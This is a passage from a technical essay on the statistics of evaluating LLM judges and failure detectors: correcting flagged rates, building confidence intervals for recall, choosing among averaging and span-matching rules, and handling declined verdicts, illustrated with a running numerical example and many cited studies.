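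J is also a poor guide to how much work a detector creates for reviewers. The variant with 190 false alarms has the same J as the original, but its precision is 0.20 rather than 0.51. When the judges Ghafouri tested had the full record and a safety checklist, they averaged a J of 0.83 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 6% of the correct runs. If 1% of runs contained such an error, about one flag in eight would be right. Collot and colleagues themselves advise looking at the four counts as well as J, and they note that a safety team may care much more about recall.

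### Correcting the flagged rate

Someone who knows a detector's recall and false-positive rate can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true failure rate:

estimated π = (flagged rate − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. For the old model in the example, it gives (0.078 − 0.04)/0.76 = 5%, and for the new one (0.0476 − 0.04)/0.76 = 1%.

Without the correction, this detector's misses and false alarms cancel only when about 17% of responses are bad (0.04/(0.04 + 0.20)). The flagged rate overstates the failure rate of any model that fails less often than this and understates it for any model that fails more often.

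Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply the correction to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate recall and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of responses with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. The confidence interval has to allow for errors in these estimates as well as for chance in the new responses. With n new responses, a flagged rate of f, and a calibration sample of m₁ bad and m₀ good responses, the standard error is approximately:

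(1/J) · √( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)²·specificity·(1 − specificity)/m₀ + π²·recall·(1 − recall)/m₁ )

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs slightly to make the interval more reliable in small samples and cut off any part below 0 or above 1. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

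Suppose a developer uses the 1,000 labelled responses in the running example as the calibration sample and then runs the detector on 10,000 responses from the new model. It flags 4.76% of them. The estimated share of bad responses is 1%, but the interval runs from 0 to 2.7%. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so running the detector on a million responses would hardly narrow the interval.

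This affects which responses people should label. Including more bad responses in a labelled set improves the estimate of recall, but specificity matters more here. If the calibration sample contained 500 bad and 500 good responses instead of 50 and 950, the margin of error would grow from 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, such as ten responses of each class, and using its error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the classes. A developer can only partly control this division, because nobody knows a response's class before labelling it.

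Sometimes you only need to know whether a model's failure rate exceeds a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this by comparing the flagged rate with a cutoff that accounts for the judge's estimated error rates and their uncertainty. For the detector in the example, a failure limit of 2% corresponds to a flagged rate of 5.5%, before any allowance for uncertainty.

### How one percentage point of specificity can ruin the estimate

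If the detector flags 4.8% of the new model's responses, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.3% |
| 0.96 | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | −0.3% |

The specificity of 0.95 is plausible, even though it produces a negative failure rate, which is impossible. With 950 good responses in the calibration sample, the standard error of the specificity is about 0.006, so an error of 0.01 would not be unusual. Replacing the negative estimate with zero gives a possible value but adds no information.

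The problem is worst when failures are rare, because nearly all the flags are false alarms and the estimate depends on the difference between two similar numbers. It also gets worse as J falls, since dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator.

The correction doesn't help when a detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which an LLM judge monitoring transaction agents reported no defects in a batch that contained some.

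### When human labels alone are better

A developer with human labels for 1,000 responses could also skip the detector and report the share that people called bad. This is often better when bad responses are rare.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has the lower variance, assuming that the judge can process unlimited responses for free and that the human labels come from a random sample. For large samples, their condition is:

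π(1 − π) ≥ [(1 − π)·specificity·(1 − specificity) + π·recall·(1 − recall)] / J²

This condition simplifies to an MCC of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. The detector in the running example barely meets this threshold at a base rate of 10%, where its MCC is 0.712, but falls below it at 5%, where its MCC is 0.62. At 5%, the corrected estimate would need about 1.6 times as many human labels to be as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. At 1%, it would need about seven times as many.

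Current LLM judges often fail to meet the condition too. Lee and colleagues tested seven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on estimating how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred one model's answers to those of other models, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so these results may be weak evidence about judges that look for clear-cut errors.

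The choice isn't only between the correction and human labels, because an estimate can combine them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the flagged rate on the new responses and subtracts the amount by which the detector overcounted on the labelled ones. A tuned version starts from the human labels instead:

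estimated π = human rate + λ · (flagged rate on new responses − flagged rate on labelled responses)

The weight λ is small when the detector's flags are only weakly related to the human labels. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, so with a well-chosen λ it should be at least as accurate in large samples as an estimate from those labels alone.

Suppose the old model produces 10,000 more responses and the detector flags 8.8% of them, compared with 7.8% of the labelled 1,000. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 6.3%. Basic prediction-powered inference subtracts the overcount of 2.8 percentage points and gives 6.0%. The tuned version, with λ = 0.46, gives 5.5%, because only about half of the detector's flags are correct and the extra flags may partly be chance. Its interval is about 19% narrower than the one from human labels alone, roughly the improvement that 530 more human labels would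 bring.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than even basic prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width for tuned prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Since a rate must lie between 0 and 1, an interval 0.96 wide rules out almost no values.

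The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels from another model with a different failure rate, provided the detector's recall and specificity are the same for both models. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of labelled responses from the model being measured. When Lee and colleagues simulated a change in the base rate between the calibration sample and the new data, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased among the five estimators they compared.

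### Do recall and specificity carry over to a new model?

The correction assumes that the detector's recall and specificity are the same for both models, and so does the uncorrected comparison of their flagged rates. A new model may well make subtler mistakes, which would lower recall, or write good answers in a style that the detector tends to flag, which would lower specificity. If the detector wrongly flagged 7% of the new model's good responses instead of 4%, it would flag 7.7% of all the new model's responses. The fall in failures from 5% to 1% would then barely change the flagged rate, and the correction based on the old error rates would estimate a failure rate of 4.9%.

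*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption by having two LLM judges mark Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions with known answers. The last three columns show Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points. The shared correction uses one pair of error rates for both models.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared correction |
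|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

In biology, both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. They made the weaker model look better, and the shared correction magnified the mistake. All the corrected intervals excluded zero, so a reader could not have spotted the mistake from them. Even in maths, where J was similar for the two models, the correction turned a near-tie into an apparent win for Qwen.

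Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but in biology the intervals became too wide to be useful. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, got the direction right in biology but estimated a difference about three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for each model with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

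Correcting each model separately can also make a correct ranking wrong. A shared correction can't change the order of the models, because it subtracts the same number from every flagged rate and divides by the same J. Separate corrections use error rates estimated for each model, and the noise in those estimates can change the order. When Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1's uncorrected verdicts gave exactly the right order in 86% of trials, but the corrected verdicts did so in only 46%. With four times as many calibration labels, correction raised the share from 61% to 75%. It also helped two judges whose uncorrected rankings were rarely or never right.

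A detector's error rates can differ between prompts as well as between models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied a detector of unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of asking. Each condition had 48 responses, so some of the spread may be chance, and the reference labels came from another LLM. In a larger comparison of matched cases, one kind of follow-up prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the detector, but by 2.3 according to the reference labels. For another prompt, Crayton corrected the detector's estimate using separate error rates for each condition and got an increase of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

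Researchers don't always have the labels to check the assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two comments from human reviewers, so the study calls applying the rates to such pairs "plausible but untested".

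A partial remedy is to estimate error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correct the flagged rate within each group, and average the results weighted by group size. Lee and colleagues suggest this for features known to influence a judge. It requires enough labels in every group and can't correct for unmeasured differences. Labelling a random sample of the new model's responses tests the assumption directly, and those labels can also provide an estimate of the failure rate that doesn't depend on it.

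## Several error categories, marked spans and declined verdicts

A yes-or-no label treats all bad responses alike, but a response can be bad because it contains a false claim, ignores an instruction, has the wrong format or is unsafe. Each fault has its own base rate, and a detector may find one kind well and another badly. Suppose that each of the 50 bad responses in the running example has one fault, and that the detector now names a fault whenever it flags a response:

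| Fault | Bad responses | Found | False alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 30 | 29 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| False claim | 12 | 8 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Ignored instruction | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Unsafe content | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.625 |

The totals are the same as before, but most of the 40 correct flags are for formatting errors, which a simple rule might have caught. The detector missed both unsafe responses, although two cases are far too few to estimate its recall on unsafe content.

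### Three ways to average

Micro-averaging pools the decisions on all four faults before computing F1, which gives 0.625. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each fault and averages the results, which gives 0.41. Item-level aggregation combines the verdicts on each response into one, for example "bad if it has any fault", and compares that with the human verdict. Here it also gives 0.625, because the detector never confused one fault with another. If the detector had called a false claim an ignored instruction, micro-averaging would have counted a miss and a false alarm, but item-level aggregation would still have counted a correct flag.

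Rao and Callison-Burch show how far per-criterion, macro-averaged and pooled kappa can differ. Their judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a criterion that applies to 80% of responses and 0.2 on one that applies to 5%. The macro-average is 0.55, and they put the pooled kappa near 0.85.

If the judge reports each criterion as often as people do across 1,000 responses, a kappa of 0.2 on the rare criterion means that it recognises only 12 of the 50 real cases and wrongly reports 38 others. The pooled kappa is then 0.89, a little above Rao and Callison-Burch's rough figure. They attribute the high value to the common criterion's decisions, but both criteria have 1,000 decisions here. Much of the high value comes from the difference in base rates, which inflates the pooled kappa as in the earlier two-question example. Random guesses that match each criterion's base rate would give a pooled kappa of 0.58.

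The item-level kappa depends on the rule for combining the criteria. If the two criteria are unrelated, and the judge's mistakes on them are also unrelated, kappa is 0.20 when a response counts only if both criteria apply and 0.86 when either is enough. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three levels for any rubric with more than a few criteria.

None of the three reflects how serious a fault is. Macro-averaging gives unsafe content the same weight as a formatting error, which is probably too little, and micro-averaging gives it almost none. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem with item-level scores. A single formatting slip in a long record of an agent's work should be noted because it may recur, but it shouldn't lower the whole record's score if it didn't affect the reasoning. The paper suggests weighting errors by severity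 and effect on the outcome.

### What overall agreement hides about agent failures

Several research groups have sorted the failures of AI agents into categories and checked the categories against human labels. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces (records of the agents' steps), and their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.88. However, a failure mode that occurs in 5% of traces has an almost 50% chance of appearing in none of the 15.

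MAST also has an LLM judge, which matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). If these figures cover a separate yes-or-no decision for each failure mode, they imply that about 15% of the answers were "yes", so a judge that never reported a failure would have been right about 85% of the time.

*Ask Your Advisor* uses the 94% as a reference point for its own check, in which a person and an LLM judge chose the same main failure mode for 35 of 40 traces (87.5%). The two percentages may not be comparable, because this check involved picking one of 14 modes, while the 94% came from answering 14 yes-or-no questions. The sample is also too small to show how well the judge recognises any single mode, with fewer than three traces per mode on average.

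Merging categories doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broader patterns and trained its annotators on examples first. Three annotators still reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.62 on the main category.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a breakdown by category. The study used an LLM judge to sort 30,000 outputs of compressed models by type of reasoning failure. Two people agreed closely on the categories, with a kappa of 0.906. Two LLM judges then labelled another 600 outputs and agreed on 71.3% of them:

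| Category | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| No failure | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | 82.2% |
| Shortcut collapse | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | 38.8% |
| Overcounting (needless work after reaching the answer) | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing (an early error that spreads unnoticed) | 0% |

The last two categories made up at most a tenth of the sample, so even perfect agreement on them would have raised the overall figure by less than ten percentage points. The high human kappa shows that people can apply the taxonomy, but not that the LLM judge applies it the same way.

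In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 agent traces, using about 20 categories. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the errors, and about 44% of those had little impact. Failures of the services an agent relies on are rare but can ruin a whole run. A detector's pooled score on this set therefore depends mostly on how well it finds common and often harmless errors.

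Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge on one half of the dataset, had an overall category F1 of 0.39 on that half. Its F1 for individual categories ranged from 0.70 for drifting away from the goal to 0 for losing track of earlier context. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but their overall scores could still obscure equally large gaps between categories.

The evidence for TRAIL's human labels is less detailed. Reviewers checked 1,141 steps from 63 traces and revised the labels on 5.63% of the steps in one part and 5.31% in the other, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But most steps contain no error, and if 29% of the reviewed steps were faulty, as in the whole dataset, the roughly 62 revisions would equal almost a fifth of the faulty steps. The revisions were also concentrated in a few categories, mainly wasted resources and hallucinations.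 Reviewers who see the first annotator's label may also accept doubtful labels they would not have chosen themselves.

People can agree that an answer is wrong but disagree about what kind of error it contains. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers and the study's main rater agreed on whether an answer was correct with a kappa of 0.932. They agreed on whether the wrong answers showed one particular type of reasoning failure in 50.7% of 142 cases, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.093. The category may be too vague for anyone to apply, or the main rater may apply it in an unusual way. To help separate these explanations, another native speaker for each language labeled the same cases without seeing the earlier verdicts.

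*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) had two separate panels of three people label 182 failed agent runs, and computed kappa for each category. Its LLM judge then used only the 12 categories considered trustworthy. This makes the judge's labels easier to interpret, but failures in the dropped categories still occur and the judge can no longer report them.

### Matching marked errors

Some detectors also mark where the error is, which makes a flag much easier for a person to check. But annotators who agree that a response contains an error may disagree about where it is. In *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how-to instructions, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.307 when annotators had to agree on where the first serious failure was. The study therefore validated its judge on whether the instructions contained any such failure.

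Computing precision and recall for marked passages, or spans, requires a rule for when two spans match. Take the sentence "Paris, founded in 1850, lies on the Rhine", in which a person marks "1850" and "Rhine". Three rules are common:

- Exact match requires both spans to start and end at the same characters.
- Any overlap accepts two spans that share at least one character.
- Overlap with partial credit gives each matched pair its own precision (the share of the detector's span that the person marked) and recall (the share of the person's span that the detector marked). It then averages precision over the detector's spans and recall over the person's, with unmatched spans counting as zero.

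Each span can match at most one other. The rules give very different F1 scores for two possible detectors:

| The detector marks | Exact match | Any overlap | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in 1850" and "Rhine" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| "Paris, founded in 1850," and "lies on the Rhine" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Under exact match, the first detector gets no credit for its span because it included the word "in". If any overlap counts as a match, the second detector gets full credit even though it marked almost the entire sentence.

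The official measure at WMT in 2025 instead counted characters. Lavie and colleagues describe it as a character-level F1 that gives half credit when the detector marks the right text but gets the severity wrong. Long errors therefore count for more than short ones. A detector that finds a clumsy 60-character clause but misses a wrong four-digit year has a character-level recall of 0.94, although it found only one of the two errors.

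### How one system ranked both first and last

*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) used WMT's 2025 data to compare 13 systems that mark translation errors. The table shows three of them, scored with partial credit. Precision, recall and F1 are micro-averaged, so each is computed from the pooled spans of all translations in a language pair. The last column ranks the systems by macro-averaged F1, which is computed for each translation and then averaged.

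| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Micro rank | Macro rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 1 | 10 |
| AIP (secondary entry) | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 6 | 3 |
| AutoLQA41 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA41 came last under micro-averaging and first under macro-averaging, and it did so under all three matching rules.

The reversal comes from translations without errors, which made up between 19% and 77% of the test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined. If neither the person nor the system marks anything, the F1 formula gives 0/0, and researchers usually set the score to 1 because the system was right. If the system marks one or more spans in such a translation, it scores 0. A program that never marks anything therefore has a micro-F1 of 0, but its macro-F1 equals the share of error-free translations, which could be as high as 0.77. AutoLQA41 marked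 few errors, so it got many of these perfect scores.

The effect would be even larger in the running example, where 95% of responses are good. A program that marks nothing would have a macro-F1 of 0.950. The detector would score 1 on 912 good responses and 0 on the 38 false alarms and 10 misses. Even if it perfectly marked the faults in the 40 bad responses it catches, its macro-F1 would be only 0.952, and with less precise marks it could easily score below the program that marks nothing. Averaging F1 over responses therefore has the same main weakness as accuracy.

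Nobody knows the correct ranking of the 13 systems, so Perrella and colleagues needed another way to decide which measure to trust. They deliberately made four LLMs' error markings worse. A sound measure should give the worsened markings a lower score.

First they deleted marked errors at random, which lowers recall and leaves precision about the same on average. Micro-averaged F1 fell as they deleted more, but macro-averaged F1 rose. In another version, they deleted the mark from every translation in which the LLM had found exactly one error. This raised the macro-average further, because more translations had no marks. They also added characters to both sides of the marked spans. The score that counts any overlap as a match went up, the exact-match score dropped to almost zero after a small extension, and the partial-credit score declined as the spans grew.

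They recommend partial credit with micro-averaging. Micro-averaging has a drawback too, since one response with 20 errors counts as much as 20 responses with one error each, but it doesn't reward a detector for marking nothing.

Scores for marked spans need a human baseline even more than yes-or-no scores do. With the recommended measure, human annotators had F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.44 against one another on four earlier test sets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.26 and 0.40. An F1 of 0.40 would be poor for many yes-or-no tasks, but here it is about what a professional annotator scores.

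Scores fall further when the error category must also match. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel summaries. For the longer hotel descriptions, F1 between two groups of workers was 0.34 when spans only had to overlap and 0.20 when the error category also had to match. GPT-4o marked 258 errors in these summaries, compared with 176 and 154 for the two groups, while o3-mini marked far too few. The number of marked errors should therefore be reported with F1.

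### Declined and invalid verdicts

An LLM judge may answer "cannot assess" when a response contains too little information, and people sometimes do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example with 100 verdicts on whether responses meet a criterion:

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| People: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
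| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Researchers usually handle the declined verdicts in one of three ways:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Verdicts used | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 for "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Count as "unmet" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Keep as a third class | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 | – |

Excluding declined verdicts measures how often the judge is right when both it and the person commit to an answer. Counting them as "unmet" measures whether the judge recognises responses that clearly meet the criterion. Keeping three classes also tests whether the judge declines in the same cases as people. Choosing among three classes is harder than choosing between two, so the three-class accuracy of 0.60 doesn't mean that the judge is worse than one with a two-class accuracy of 0.70.

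Excluding declined verdicts tends to inflate a detector's score, because the detector probably declines the hard cases. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of cases with a usable verdict, alongside the result. They note that a kappa of 0.7 with 40% of cases declined is not comparable with the same kappa with 5% declined. Coverage here is 70%.

When a detector of bad responses declines to give a verdict, the developer also has to decide whether to count that as a flag. Suppose the detector in the running example can now decline, and does so on 100 responses. The 100 consist of 8 of the 10 bad responses it used to miss, 30 of its 38 false alarms and 62 good responses it used to leave unflagged.

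| Treatment of the 100 declined responses | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Count as unflagged | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Count as flagged | 0.96 | 0.32 |

If the developer sends users the responses that the detector declined to judge, the second row describes the detector's performance. If a person reads those responses instead, the third row describes it, and that person reads 148 responses rather than 78 to find 8 more bad ones. The first row applies to neither arrangement, although it looks best overall.

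Invalid outputs, such as a verdict that a program can't read, raise the same issue. A developer can often run the judge again, but should state how they handle any cases that still fail. Three of the eight models tested on TRAIL could not process its software-engineering traces, which were too long for them. Deshpande and colleagues report no score for these models on those traces, which is reasonable for a comparison of judging ability. A developer who needs a detector for such traces should treat the missing score as a failure.

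Exclusions can also distort the reported mix of categories. *Ask Your Advisor* counts runs without a recoverable trace as failures in its main results but leaves them out when it calculates how common each failure mode is. If crashes are more likely than other failures to destroy the trace, the breakdown will understate their share.

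## How few bad responses make precision and recall unreliable

The uncertainty of a recall figure depends on the number of bad responses in the labelled set. In the running example, recall is calculated from only the 50 bad responses among the 1,000. Labelling 10,000 more good responses would improve the estimate of specificity but leave recall as uncertain as before.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the variance of recall measured on a random sample of N responses:

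variance = recall·(1 − recall) / (N·π)

The product N·π is the expected number of bad responses. The corresponding formula for accuracy divides by N alone, so a paper can report a reliable accuracy alongside a nearly useless recall. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) points out that a large test set can still contain few cases of a particular class.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests a detector that sorts texts into safe ones, malicious instructions and a "suspicious" class between the two. On 659 test records, the detector had a recall of 0.994 for malicious instructions and an overall accuracy of 0.974. Only six records were suspicious, and the detector recognised one of them, so the 95% interval for its recall on that class runs from 0.03 to 0.56. It at least labelled four of the five it missed as malicious rather than safe.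 The overall accuracy is almost no guide to performance on the suspicious class, which makes up less than 1% of the records.

### Confidence intervals for recall

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For recall, the Wilson interval is a good default. With p for the observed recall, n for the number of bad responses and z = 1.96, it is:

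(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The detector in the running example catches 40 of 50 bad responses. The formula gives (0.838 ± 0.117)/1.077, so the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.89. Here are four kinds of interval for three possible results:

| Bad responses caught | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 0.69–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 | 0.66–0.90 | 0.67–0.89 |
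| 8 of 10 | 0.55–1.05 | 0.49–0.94 | 0.44–0.97 | 0.48–0.94 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.44–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 | 0.40–0.99 |

The choice of interval method hardly matters with 50 bad responses, but with ten, the normal interval, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), includes impossible values above 1, and with three, it has no width. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting failures in LLM output, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. A model that failed on all 180 of its prompts would get a normal interval of 100% to 100%, as if the result were certain.

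The exact interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, comes from the binomial distribution. If a detector catches 8 out of 10 bad responses, the lower limit is 0.44, because a detector with that true recall would catch eight or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 0.97, because a detector with that true recall would catch eight or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible true recall, but the interval is usually wider than it needs to be to reach 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared the methods on samples of 20. Averaged over possible true values, the exact interval contained the true value 97.7% of the time, the Wilson interval 95.3% and the normal interval 85.1%.

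The Bayesian interval is based on a prior in which every recall between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating this prior with the counts gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + TP and 1 + FN, and the interval covers its middle 95%. A developer concerned only that recall may be too low can use a one-sided bound instead, as *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (2026) does for database queries that LLMs help to answer. If a detector catches 8 of 10 bad responses, there is a 95% probability that its recall is above 0.53.

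Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods for LLM evaluations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 small evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true values. Normal intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 questions the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Their main simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true values from the same flat distribution it assumes. With other distributions, its coverage was generally still no worse than the normal interval's.

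The paper is about benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Recall in the running example uses only the 50 bad responses, so it falls in that range even though the full labelled set seems safely above it.

If a detector misses none of n bad responses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n for its miss rate. The rule works because a detector with a miss rate of 3/n would catch all n with a probability of about e⁻³, or 5%. After 50 catches out of 50, recall could still be as low as 0.94. Supporting a claim that recall is at least 0.95 takes about 60 bad responses with no misses. The rule also gives an upper limit for the false-positive rate of a detector that raises no false alarms on n good responses. It is too crude for very small n, such as n = 3, where it gives a useless limit of 100%.

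### What a precise recall costs

To measure a recall near 0.8 to within five percentage points, a developer needs about

1.96² · 0.8 · 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

bad responses. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample has to contain about 4,900 responses to include that many, and at 1% it has to contain about 24,600. Accepting a margin of ten points cuts these figures to a quarter. By comparison, about 70 random labels would measure an accuracy of 0.952 to within five points. Only three or four of those 70 responses would be bad.

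Balancing the classes by discarding good responses doesn't help, because it leaves the number of bad ones unchanged. Collot and colleagues add that it wastes expensive labels. Developers can collect extra bad responses from other sources, but these need to resemble failures in real use and be found without relying on the detector under test. If people mostly label responses that the detector, or a similar one, has already flagged, they will find the failures it can detect and overstate its recall.

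### When one response decides the score

Suppose a labelled set contains five bad responses and the detector catches four. If a reviewer decides that the missed response was acceptable, recall rises from 0.80 to 1.00. In the running example, the same correction would raise recall only from 0.80 to 0.82.

A small set can also contain no bad responses, which makes recall 0/0, or the detector may flag nothing, which makes precision 0/0. Software usually returns a number anyway. According to its documentation, the *precision_recall_fscore_support* function in the Python library scikit-learn returns 0 with a warning by default. Users can instead choose to get 0 or 1 without a warning, or a "not a number" value that the function leaves out of averages.

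These settings can change the main reported result. Suppose a developer lists ten error categories, but the labelled set has no cases of two of them. If the detector has a recall of 0.80 on each of the other eight, the average recall over categories is 0.64 if the undefined values become 0, 0.84 if they become 1, and 0.80 if the function leaves them out. Reporting 0.80 is the most sensible choice, as long as the developer also states that two categories were not tested.

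Even when every value is defined, a few responses can change a macro average substantially, because the rarest category counts as much as the most common one. In the earlier breakdown by type of fault, the detector missed both unsafe responses, and its macro-averaged recall was 0.53. Catching one of them would have raised that to 0.66, and catching both would have raised it to 0.78. Pooled recall would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.82 and then 0.84. A macro average therefore needs an interval at least as much as a pooled score does. *Estimating the uncertainty of average F1 scores* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2015) presents a Bayesian method that covers both.

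### The best of many detectors

Developers usually try several models, prompts and thresholds for a detector and report the version with the best score, even though that version scored best partly by luck.

Suppose 20 prompts for an LLM judge all have a true recall of 0.80 and make their mistakes independently. On a labelled set with ten bad responses, the chance that at least one prompt catches all ten is about 90%. With 50 bad responses, the best prompt's observed recall would still average about 0.90. Real prompts for the same model tend to miss the same responses, so the best observed recall overstates true recall by a smaller amount, but it still overstates it.

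When someone chooses the best of several noisy estimates, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, which *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls the optimizer's curse. The paper also reports that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3%, four times their share of all schools. Small schools average over fewer students, so their scores vary more and they tend to appear more often at both extremes. For the same reason, a developer who ranks topics by recall will often find the topics with the fewest bad responses at the top and bottom of the list.

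The remedy is to choose the detector on one set of labels and measure it on another, which means labeling many more responses when bad ones are scarce. Anyone without a second set should at least report how many variants they tried. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies ways of catching wrong answers that an LLM judge has accepted, reports the lowest and highest results over a grid of settings and warns readers not to use the grid to pick a setting. It also states that its intervals for six combinations of model and dataset are not corrected for multiple comparisons. If six 95% intervals were independent, the chance that at least one missed its true value would be about 26%.

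### Comparing two detectors on the same bad responses

Suppose detector A catches eight of ten bad responses and detector B catches six of the same ten. The Wilson intervals for their recall, 0.49–0.94 and 0.31–0.83, overlap a great deal, but this is a poor test of whether the detectors differ because both were run on the same responses. Some responses are easier to catch than others, so a comparison should look at how the two detectors did on each response.

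McNemar's test, which *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) recommends for this kind of data, looks only at responses that one detector caught and the other missed. If the detectors were equally good, each of these responses would be equally likely to favour either one. The result depends on how much the two sets of catches overlap:

| Caught by both | Only by A | Only by B | p-value |
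|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |

The p-value is the chance that two equally good detectors would produce a split at least this uneven. None of the three cases comes close to the usual limit of 0.05. If B caught no responses that A missed, A would have to catch at least six that B missed to get below that limit. If B caught one, A would have to catch at least eight.

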